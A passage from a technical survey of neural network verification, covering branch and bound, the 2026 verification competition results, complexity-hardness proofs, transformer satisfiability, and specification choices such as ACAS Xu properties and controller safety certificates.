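| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2 | Proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | Proved |

When x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and y = h2, which is at most 2. When x1 + x2 ≥ 0, h1 equals x1 + x2, but the upper line for the second neuron is still 1 too high at the corner (1, 1), so the bound stays at 3. Splitting the second neuron gives y = 2·x1 in one case and y = x1 + x2 in the other, and neither can exceed 2. The proof needs three final cases even though the network has four activation patterns, because the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 covers two of them.

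### Searching for counterexamples

Many tools look for a counterexample before they compute any bounds, because finding one makes the bounds unnecessary. The usual method is projected gradient descent. It starts from some input in the class, moves in the direction that most worsens the output, and returns to the class if a step leaves it. Suppose the claim were y ≤ 1.9. At (0.5, 0) the output is 1, and increasing x1 raises it fastest. Moving x1 to 1 gives y = 2, so the claim is false.

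This simple search finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds. In the competition's main track, SuperSimple, which never splits, refuted 1,007 claims with gradient search alone, while α,β-CROWN refuted 1,182. The gap was much larger for proofs, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, so splitting seems to help mainly with proving true claims.

SoundnessBench is an exception because it contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where gradient search tends to miss them. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN refuted 45 of the 60 claims. Branch and bound can help in such cases by ruling out regions that cannot contain a counterexample, which leaves less space to search.

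### Choosing what to split

A poor choice of neuron can double the work for almost no benefit. Suppose the example network had a third hidden neuron with an incoming sum between −2 and 2 and an output weight of 0.01. Splitting it would remove the error from its upper line, but that line is at most 1 too high, so it adds at most 0.01 of error to the bound on y. Verifiers therefore estimate how much each split would help. A common rule called filtered smart branching gives every neuron a rough score and then computes bounds for the most promising ones.

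A verifier can also split the inputs. In the example, cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives a bound of 4/3 on the left half and 8/3 on the right half. Cutting the right half at x2 = 0 lowers the bound on both quarters to exactly 2.5, which is just enough to prove the claim, again in three cases. Smaller boxes would bring the bound closer to 2 but never to 2 itself, because the second neuron is unstable in any box around the corner (1, 1). With these bounds, input splitting could therefore never prove y ≤ 2, which neuron splitting proves in three cases.

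Input splitting can still be the better choice when there are few inputs, since a few cuts may settle many neurons at once. Splitting every pixel of an image is infeasible, because halving each of 3,072 pixel values once would create 2^3072 boxes. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on large ReLU networks. CORA splits both at the same time.

Smooth activations such as tanh have no on and off states, but a verifier can split a neuron's input range into shorter intervals. On [−1, 1], the best straight-line approximation to tanh has a maximum error of about 0.055. On [0, 1], the maximum error is about 0.041, so one split reduces it by about a quarter. Tanh is never exactly linear on any interval, so this method may never prove a claim that holds with zero margin.

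### Adding the split to the bounds

The last step of bound propagation maximises a linear function over a box. Each split complicates this step by adding an inequality such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so the remaining region is no longer a box. A linear-programming solver could handle the inequality, but running one for every case is slow. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, instead builds the inequality into the linear function.

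If z ≤ 0 throughout a case, then −βz ≥ 0 for any β ≥ 0. Adding this term to an upper bound gives another valid upper bound, and a good choice of β can lower its maximum over the box. For a neuron that is on, the term is +βz. The verifier adjusts each β by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN adjusts slopes, and a GPU can do this for many cases at once.

The three cases in the example can be settled without the β terms. But suppose the output were y + x1. When both neurons are off, the output equals x1, and the box alone gives an upper bound of 1. With β = 1/2 for each neuron, the two extra terms are −(x1 + x2)/2 and −(x1 − x2)/2, which add up to −x1. The bound becomes x1 − x1 = 0. This is exact, because both neurons can be off only when x1 ≤ 0.

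### Why the number of cases matters

Branch and bound saves work when it can discard many activation patterns together. If a network has 300 unstable neurons and a case is settled after 20 splits, that case eliminates up to 2^280 conceivable patterns. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases across five image classifiers.

This saving disappears if the bounds stay loose. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* describes the search tree as growing exponentially, so verifiers recompute the bounds after each split to close cases early. If every path needed 40 splits, there would be about 10^12 final cases, which would take about three and a half years to check at 10,000 cases per second. Ten more splits per path would raise that to roughly 3,600 years. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so faster computers are unlikely to eliminate this problem.

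Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The competition benchmark ReluSplitter contains existing networks modified so that some stable neurons become unstable but the output for every input stays the same. It also includes some of the original networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in the benchmark, while Bright, a newer branch-and-bound tool, solved 68% and SuperSimple solved 43%.

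Ren and colleagues try to reduce the number of cases a verifier has to bound to reach a proof. They found that the margin usually rises with each split. On four of their five networks, it never fell along 97 to 99% of paths, but on the fifth this was true of only 72%. It can fall because α-CROWN picks new slopes for each case. An ordinary verifier bounds every case along a path until one closes. Their method fixes several neurons at once, and more at each step, until the margin becomes positive. It then searches backwards for the earliest point where the case closes, because a case with fewer fixed neurons covers more patterns. Across 500 problems, this cut the average running time by 17 to 30%, depending on the network.

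### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run every year since 2020. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them all on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Most teams chose a machine with one 24-gigabyte GPU.

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which under the rules should total no more than six hours. The limit was 20 seconds per problem for a small sentence classifier, 100 seconds for several image benchmarks and up to 480 seconds for traffic signs. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum total is 2,400.

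| Tool | Points | Proved | Refuted | Total decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the problems, but this figure makes verification look easier than it is. Nearly a third of the problems come from the sentence classifier, which has only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. That benchmark also supplied 662 of α,β-CROWN's 1,182 refutations. Results for separate benchmarks are more informative:

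| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs covered | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements | 100% | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Whole state space, 2 to 6 variables | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera shifts of around 0.01 mm, or tiny rotations | 99% | 99% |
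| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to 3,072 pixel values | 80% | 79% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 100% | 88.9% |

The input classes for the larger networks are mostly very small. A change of 1/255, for example, is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. But for the tiny controller networks, the tools could answer questions about the whole state space. The VGG16 result is impressive for a network of that size, but it covers only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes.

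A tool can have a high solve rate without proving much. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the problems by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any claims. On 60 problems from networks trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN solved 63%, but the proposer had deliberately included many that had timed out before. The CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer benchmarks also left out many images that basic CROWN could handle, so the rates for typical images would probably be higher.

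Although ACT came tenth overall, it reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Before the contest, the benchmark's proposers had removed problems on which gradient search could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. The organisers accepted ACT's answers, but without a checkable proof or agreement from another strong tool, the 77 extra proofs deserve caution. Those 77 also account for most of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN lost.

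The competition also favours experienced teams in some ways. Many teams tune their settings, so an ordinary user may get worse results. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped propose at least seven of the 24 benchmarks, but this probably doesn't explain the winner's success, because Vibecheck did nearly as well on most of those seven.

### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from a person's instructions. Their group's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh.

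The team says Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and adjustable slopes with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Most of these techniques were already in the literature, and a large team has spent years developing α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck's result suggests that an AI agent can now quickly turn published verification methods into a competitive tool, at least with an expert in charge. Bak has worked on neural network verifiers for years and proposed three of the main track's benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence of what a beginner could achieve.

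A verifier is only useful if its proofs are correct, and it is natural to worry that they may not be when the code was written largely by AI. The judges marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers wrong and none of Vibecheck's. Vibecheck also correctly answered all 100 problems in a benchmark whose answers were known in advance. This is good evidence that its proofs are correct, though an incorrect proof can go unnoticed when nobody knows the answer and no other tool finds a counterexample.

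### Reusing work between questions

The competition treats every problem separately, but users often ask a series of similar questions about one network. To find the largest safe change to an image, for example, a user might test a change of 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.075. A verifier that starts from scratch each time will rule out many of the same cases again.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save each combination of neuron states that a verifier has ruled out and call it a conflict. In the example, no input with the first neuron off can give y > 2.5, so "first neuron off" is a conflict. The other two final cases give the conflicts "both on" and "first on, second off".

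These conflicts remain valid if the new input set lies inside the old one and every output that violates the new claim also violates the old one, as with a smaller square or the weaker claim y ≤ 2.6. They can fail on a larger square. For example, if x1 and x2 could range from −1.5 to 1.5, the point (1.4, −1.5) would turn the first neuron off and give y = 2.9.

This restricts what a search for the largest safe change can reuse. Suppose the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.10 and proves the claim at 0.05. The test at 0.075 can reuse the conflicts from 0.10, because its input set is smaller, but it can't safely reuse those from 0.05. A failed test can therefore help the next test more than a successful one, provided the verifier ruled out some cases before it found the counterexample.

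The verifier adds the conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold. After computing bounds for a new case, the verifier uses the solver to check whether the case contains a known conflict, and discards the case if it does. The solver can also determine whether other neurons are on or off. For example, if a conflict rules out two neurons both being on, and the first is on in the current case, the second must be off, so the verifier doesn't need to try both options.

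Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They tested it on finding safe distances, repeatedly splitting inputs, and finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees a given prediction, with speedups of up to 1.9 times. NeuralSAT learns from conflicts within a single problem, and α,β-CROWN turns settled cases into cutting planes for a similar purpose.

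## Why no method is fast on every network

Branch and bound always finishes on a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with each extra neuron. Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs, whatever algorithm is used. Its results give strong evidence that no method can avoid this kind of growth on every network.

### Finding a counterexample and proving there is none

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Such an algorithm runs in polynomial time, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence checkable in polynomial time. The question of whether a network has a counterexample is in NP. As Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026)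 explain in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, an activation pattern can serve as the certificate. Given the pattern, a linear program can find a counterexample that matches it or show that none does.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Despite decades of work, nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe none exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

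Verifying a network means answering the opposite question, whether the property holds for every input. A "no" answer has a short certificate, a single counterexample that anyone can run, while a proof of "yes" may have to cover a huge number of cases. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. An algorithm that always answers one question also answers the other, so in that sense they are equally hard. But if NP and coNP are different, as most researchers also believe, then no system of quickly checkable proofs has a proof of polynomial length for every true property. Even a verifier that always made the best choice of what to split would then be slow on some networks.

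### A logic formula written as a network

The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. A common choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", where each variable is either true or false and each of the three parts is called a literal. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2^n assignments.

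Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, translates such a formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). If A's input is a, the literal "A" has value a and the literal "not A" has value 1 − a. Every clause gets four ReLUs:

- one for each literal, computing ReLU(v − 1/2) from the literal's value v, with output weight 2/3
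- one overflow neuron, computing ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3), with output weight −1

The network's output is the sum over all clauses. The clause "A or B or not C" works out as follows.

| Inputs a, b, c | Literal values | From the literal neurons | Overflow neuron | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
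| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.167 | −0.167 |

A false clause contributes 0. A true clause contributes 1/3 however many of its literals are true, because the overflow neuron cancels the surplus.

The last two rows matter because a verifier has to consider every input in the box, including those that stand for neither true nor false. Soltanalian proves that rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, because it never lowers any clause's contribution. For v between 0 and 1, ReLU(v − 1/2) is at most v/2, so the literal neurons together contribute at most the average of the three values. The overflow neuron subtracts whatever part of that average exceeds 1/3, so no clause contributes more than 1/3. If rounding makes a clause false, all three of its values were at most 1/2 before rounding,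 so its literal neurons were off and it contributed at most 0.

The maximum over the whole box is therefore (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. This maximum is m/3 if some assignment satisfies the formula and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays at or below (m − 1)/3 would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. To check the result, Soltanalian built networks with 72 to 188 ReLUs from 18 random formulas, and an integer-programming solver found maxima that matched (m − u)/3 to within rounding error.

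A small example shows the problem a verifier faces. A formula with three variables contains all eight clauses that use each variable once, with or without "not". Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the maximum of y is 7/3 and the claim y ≤ 2.5 is true. Replacing the clause that fails when all three variables are false with a copy of one of the others makes the formula satisfiable. The maximum then rises to 8/3, and the claim is false.

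The triangle relaxation, the tightest way to relax neurons one at a time, gives 8/3 for both networks. With every input at 1/2, each literal neuron actually outputs 0, but the triangle allows 1/4, so every clause contributes 1/3. For any formula with m clauses in this encoding, the relaxation gives m/3 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. A verifier therefore needs splitting, or constraints that link several neurons, to tell the two cases apart.

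### Restrictions that leave the problem hard

Katz and colleagues gave the first hardness argument for ReLU networks in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex. According to Alsmann and colleagues, that paper claimed that verification is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021. Researchers have since mostly studied whether verification becomes easy for simpler networks or smaller input classes.

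Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. According to the paper, the earlier argument by Katz and colleagues needed only one hidden layer but used more outputs than inputs. A 2018 result by Weng and colleagues covered a single output, but only for networks of unlimited depth.

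Their network has one input for each node of a graph. For every edge between nodes i and j, it adds w·|xi − xj| to the output, where the edge's weight w can be positive or negative. This takes two ReLUs per edge. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the total weight of the edges that join a node with input 0 to a node with input 1. Deciding whether some choice of 0s and 1s makes this total positive is NP-hard.

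This network has no biases, so halving the input halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. The problem therefore stays hard for any input class that contains even a tiny ball around the origin. Shrinking the box usually leaves fewer unstable neurons, but in the graph network the kink of every neuron passes through the origin, so every neuron is unstable in any box around the origin, however small.

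Verification can be slow even for networks with few inputs, although the number of activation patterns then grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that lists every linear region. Its running time grows roughly like n^(hd) for h hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs. With one layer of 1,000 neurons and five inputs, that is 10^15 steps. An algorithm whose time grew like 2^d·n² would need only about 32 million, but they prove that no algorithm can confine the exponential growth to d in this way, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. If 3-SAT also needs time exponential in the number of variables (the Exponential Time Hypothesis), the exponent of the network's size has to grow in proportion to d. For a fixed number of layers, listing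 the regions is then essentially the best possible worst-case method.

The proof starts from another hard problem, which is to choose one person from each of k teams so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. The network has one input per team, whose value picks a member of that team. Each person gets a number, and no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21. The network adds a narrow spike to its output wherever an input is close to the number of someone on its team, and another wherever two inputs add up to the sum for two people who know each other. With three teams, the output reaches 6 if a suitable group exists and never exceeds 5 otherwise.

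Subtracting 5 from the output makes the maximum 1 in the first case and at most 0 in the second. An algorithm that estimated the maximum to within any factor, even a million, could distinguish the two cases, so approximating the maximum this way is NP-hard too. This argument depends on the maximum being close to zero, and it does not rule out useful estimates with a fixed absolute error.

Froese and colleagues prove similar results for the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and approximating it to within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two. If depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even when the network takes a single number as input, because the early layers can extract the number's digits one by one and pass them to later layers that evaluate a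 formula.

If a network's weights after the first layer are all non-negative, its output is convex, and one version of the Lipschitz constant (with input changes measured by the sum of their absolute values) takes only polynomial time to compute. Checking whether an arbitrary network is convex is fast with one hidden layer but hard with two or more. It can therefore be hard even to tell whether a corner check is valid for a deep network.

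Verification is also hard for narrow networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it stays NP-hard for deep ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer, even if the output is guaranteed to be either acceptable or wrong by at least a fixed margin. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that limiting width alone cannot make verification tractable.

Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification remains NP-complete when the network uses rounded arithmetic with a fixed number of bits and the specification consists of linear constraints. They attribute the greater difficulty found in an earlier result to its richer specification language, which can refer to individual bits, rather than to rounding.

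Other questions about networks are at least as hard. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) classifies two more tasks as coNP-complete: checking that two networks agree on every input, and checking that an output never falls when a chosen input rises. Detecting a backdoor, a trigger pattern that forces a chosen answer whatever the rest of the input, is harder. The verifier has to find a trigger that works for every input, and this problem is one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. If the weights are uncertain, verification is hard even for a network with no activation functions, because the output depends on products of unknown weights from different layers.

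### Small random changes to the weights

Small random changes can sometimes make a hard problem easy. The simplex algorithm for linear programs can take exponential time on specially built problems, but in 2004 Spielman and Teng showed that slightly perturbing such a problem at random makes the expected time polynomial. Their approach, called smoothed analysis, helps explain why simplex is fast in practice. The clause network has weights of exactly 2/3 and kinks at exactly 1/2, so one might hope that adding a little noise to the weights would make it easy too.

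In Soltanalian's main theorem, an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11, or about 0.0005, before being rounded and cut off at ±2. Even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier can have an expected running time that is polynomial for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers think they cannot. The theorem already holds for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron takes at most three inputs, with every input between 0 and 1.

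The proof needs formulas that are far from satisfiable. In 2001 Håstad showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, even if every formula is promised to be one or the other. The network's maximum is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of about 0.0167m on each side. The noise moves the output by an average of at most about 0.009m. Since the margin and this bound both grow in proportion to m, the same noise level works for networks of every size, and the chance that noise makes the answer wrong is at most e^(−m/8). For the smallest formulas in the proof, which have 64 clauses, that is less than 0.04%.

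If the two kinds of formula differed by only one clause, the margin would stay at 1/6 while the total noise grew. Soltanalian compared the two cases numerically by joining up to 128 copies of a small network. The noise level at which a simple bound still guaranteed the answer half the time stayed near 0.0011 in the family with a growing margin, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 in the family with a fixed margin.

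The theorem still concerns networks that an adversary chose, with the input box and the threshold left unperturbed. Soltanalian says the theorem doesn't predict running times on trained networks.

### Transformers

A ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can in principle read a text of any length. A transformer encoder reads a whole text and produces an output, which in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) is either accept or reject. The paper studies whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. Verifying that an encoder never accepts a forbidden kind of text would require answering a similar question.

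The problem is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders, meaning that no algorithm always gives the right answer, even with unlimited time. These encoders use exact arithmetic and accept texts of any length. Each token's input includes its position number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. Attention uses hardmax instead of softmax, so the highest-scoring token gets all the weight, or tied tokens share it equally.

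The proof uses a kind of tiling puzzle that no algorithm can solve in every case. Given some types of square tile and rules about which may be neighbours, the puzzle is to decide whether the tiles can fill some triangle with rows of 1, 2, 3 and more tiles, starting and ending with specified tiles. The triangle may be any size. A text can list the tiles row by row. The encoder uses the position sums to work out each tile's row and column, then uses attention to fetch the tile's neighbours and check the rules. A four-layer encoder accepts exactly the texts that describe a valid tiling. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits in the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

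Limiting the precision or the length makes the problem decidable but leaves it hard. The table uses the class NEXPTIME, which is like NP except that certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

| Texts allowed | Arithmetic and position codes | Does the encoder accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | Exact, or precision growing with length | Undecidable |
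| Any length | Fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | In NEXPTIME |
| Any length | Fixed number of bits, any position codes | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Up to n tokens, n written as n tally marks | Any class that includes the idealised encoders | NP-complete |
| Up to n tokens, n written in binary | Any class that includes the idealised encoders | NEXPTIME-complete |

An encoder with a fixed number of bits and repeating position codes can't distinguish all long texts from one another. If it accepts a very long text, one can cut some stretches without changing the answer, so it also accepts a text of at most exponential length.

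The last two rows describe the same search. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description, and a limit of one million tokens takes 20 digits to write in binary but a million tally marks. Guessing a million-token text and running the encoder on it therefore takes polynomial time if the limit is written in tally marks, and exponential time if it is written in binary.

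Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found an even harder case with fixed precision. In their transformers, masks let a token attend only to earlier tokens, or only to later ones, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Such a model can count to 2^(2^N) with a description of size polynomial in N, so the length of the shortest text it accepts can be doubly exponential in N. Deciding whether it accepts any text is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The encoders that Sälzer and colleagues study have no such masks, which probably accounts for the difference.

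A deployed language model with a maximum text length and fixed precision has finitely many possible inputs, so undecidability doesn't apply to it. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their undecidability and hardness results hold for softmax, which real transformers use.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Unless P = NP, no verifier for ReLU networks can be sound, complete and fast on every network, though a verifier can have any two of these. Bound propagation is sound and fast but incomplete, and no hardness result rules out using it to prove many useful properties. Branch and bound is sound and complete, and although it isn't guaranteed to be fast, it can still be fast on the networks people want to verify.

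NP-hardness describes how the worst case grows over an infinite family of networks, so it doesn't determine how hard any particular network is to verify. Most of the proofs above use networks built to encode a puzzle, and training may rarely produce anything similar. In the competitions, verifiers handled many trained networks but also timed out often. If a network has only 20 unstable neurons, solving about a million linear programs is enough to settle any linear claim about it, however many other neurons it has. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) proposes a "Difficulty Profile" that combines several measurable quantities for a single verification problem.

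A network can also be hard for one method and easy for another. One example adds up the outputs of 128 copies of the eight-clause network whose maximum is 7/3, with each copy given its own three inputs. The combined network has 4,096 ReLUs and 384 inputs. The claim to verify is that its output never exceeds 320, which is 2.5 per copy.

Suppose a verifier uses only neuron-by-neuron relaxations and neuron splits. Its first bound is 128 × 8/3, or about 341. Each copy adds 8/3 to the bound until the verifier splits one of its neurons. After that, the copy still adds at least 7/3 in any case that contains a corner of the box, so the verifier must split neurons in at least 64 copies to close such a case. The first split in each copy leaves corners on both sides, so the proof needs at least 2^64 final cases. At 10,000 cases per second, checking them would take about 58 million years.

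The copies share no inputs, however, so each one can be maximized separately and the results added. The rounding argument shows that each copy reaches its maximum at one of its eight corners. Running one copy on all eight gives a maximum of 7/3, so the maximum for all 128 copies is 128 × 7/3, or about 299, which proves the claim.

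## Choosing the inputs and the property: from small neighbourhoods to the whole input space

A verifier proves or refutes whatever specification it receives, so someone still has to choose one worth proving. How much of the input space a proof can cover depends mostly on how many input variables the network has and whether anyone can write down the correct output.

### From a box of pixels to a family of images

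The standard input class for an image classifier is a box around one photograph, in which every pixel value may change by up to ε. For a 32 × 32 colour image with ε = 1/255 (one brightness level), the box can hold 3^3072 images (more than 10^1465), all of which look the same to a person. Boxes are convenient for verifiers but a poor match for the changes that occur in real camera images. For example, sliding the photograph one pixel to the left can turn some pixels from black to white, so the shifted photograph is usually outside the box.

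MetaRoom, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, is meant to cover real camera movements. As the camera moves along a line, the image depends on one number, the camera's position. The benchmark records the minimum and maximum of each of the 5,376 pixel values over the movement, and the verifier checks the box of all images within these ranges. The box contains every image the camera would produce, but also a vast number it would never produce, because the pixels in a box vary independently. This probably helps explain why the movements in the benchmark are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

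A generative model, a network trained to produce images from a few numbers, can describe such a family more tightly. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, a generator takes a handwritten digit and a short code for how to slant it, and a classifier reads the slanted digit. The verifier treats the two as one network. The original digit's 784 pixels stay fixed and only the code varies, which leaves about eight free inputs even though the slanted images differ in many pixels. Six tools settled all 72 problems, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8.

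The same trick works for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator replaces the camera, so the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Most tools answered all 60 questions about this network. However, these proofs cover only images the generator can produce. If it never learned to reproduce the effects of glare or a dirty lens, the proofs do not cover those conditions, and the verifier cannot detect the omission.

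### Why many local proofs do not make a global one

Suppose a verifier proved that 10,000 images were robust to changes of one brightness level. Each proof would cover a box of images spanning at most three of the 256 levels of each pixel value, so covering the whole space would take more than 10^5932 boxes. Most of that space is noise that no camera would record, but the proofs would also cover few real photographs. Two photographs of the same cat usually differ by more than one level in a large share of their pixels, so a new photograph would almost certainly fall outside all 10,000 boxes. The share of test images with a proof estimates how often verification would succeed on new images, but the user has to run the verifier on each new image to get a proof for it.

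Covering the whole input space is realistic when a network has few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes, and branch and bound usually needs fewer because it only cuts where the bounds are loose. One competition benchmark covers all inputs in a square, for specially structured networks with up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. Several tools solved all 32 of its problems.

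A crude method can still fail on a very small network when the input ranges are wide. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives a toy example with 12 ReLUs and six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. The network scores "land" and "go around", and the property to prove is that "land" scores higher whenever every input lies between −1 and 1. Interval analysis only shows that the difference between the two scores is somewhere from −6,171 to 5,000. Since the difference could be positive or negative, the analysis needs tighter bounds to prove the property.

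Proving a property for every input requires a specification, which more computing power cannot supply. Engineers can say what a collision-avoidance system should advise when another aircraft is dead ahead, but nobody can say what label belongs to each point between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. Physics sometimes provides the property. In another competition benchmark, networks predict how to run a power grid, where the power arriving at each point must match the power leaving it and no line may carry too much. α,β-CROWN proved that violations stay within a set tolerance in 62 of 69 problems and disproved this in 6. These networks have 22 to 402 inputs, and even with a clear property, the proofs cover only demand close to one known pattern.

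### Aircraft collision advisories

The best-known proofs over broad ranges concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks built to replace a very large lookup table in a prototype. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five possible advisories (no action, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The 45 networks cover every combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

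Ten properties describe sensible advice. Property 1 requires the score for "no action" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Property 3 forbids the advice "no action" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In the competition, tools check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the others on one network, which gives 186 cases. The best tools proved that the property holds in 139 cases and refuted it in the other 47.

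Most of the refuted claims (39) are about property 2. It covers the same distant, slow aircraft as property 1 and requires that "no action" never get the worst of the five scores. A network that breaks this rule would probably cause a needless turn rather than a collision. This makes the large number of refutations less alarming, but they still show that networks with good average performance can break simple rules.

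These input classes are far broader than a box around an image, but they don't cover the whole input space. Property 1 applies only to distances between 55,948 feet and the maximum of 60,760. One's own speed must be at least 1,145 feet per second, out of a maximum of 1,200, and the other aircraft's speed must be at most 60. The property allows every direction and heading but covers only about 0.02% of the input space. Each proof also concerns a single advisory, so none shows that two aircraft following a series of advisories will miss each other.

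### Controllers that stay safe over time

A verifier can prove a property of a series of decisions without following the system through every future step. It can use a certificate, a tool from control theory. A certificate is a function of the current state that reduces a claim about all future times to a claim about one step.

A car approaching a wall is a simple example. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and a its strongest braking. The car is safe now if d is positive, but a car one metre from the wall at 30 metres per second will crash anyway. A better rule is d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0, which means the car still has room to stop. Every state that satisfies the rule has d ≥ 0, so the car has not hit the wall. If the controller brakes hard enough whenever d − v²/(2a) reaches zero, the next state satisfies the rule too. By induction, the car never hits the wall.

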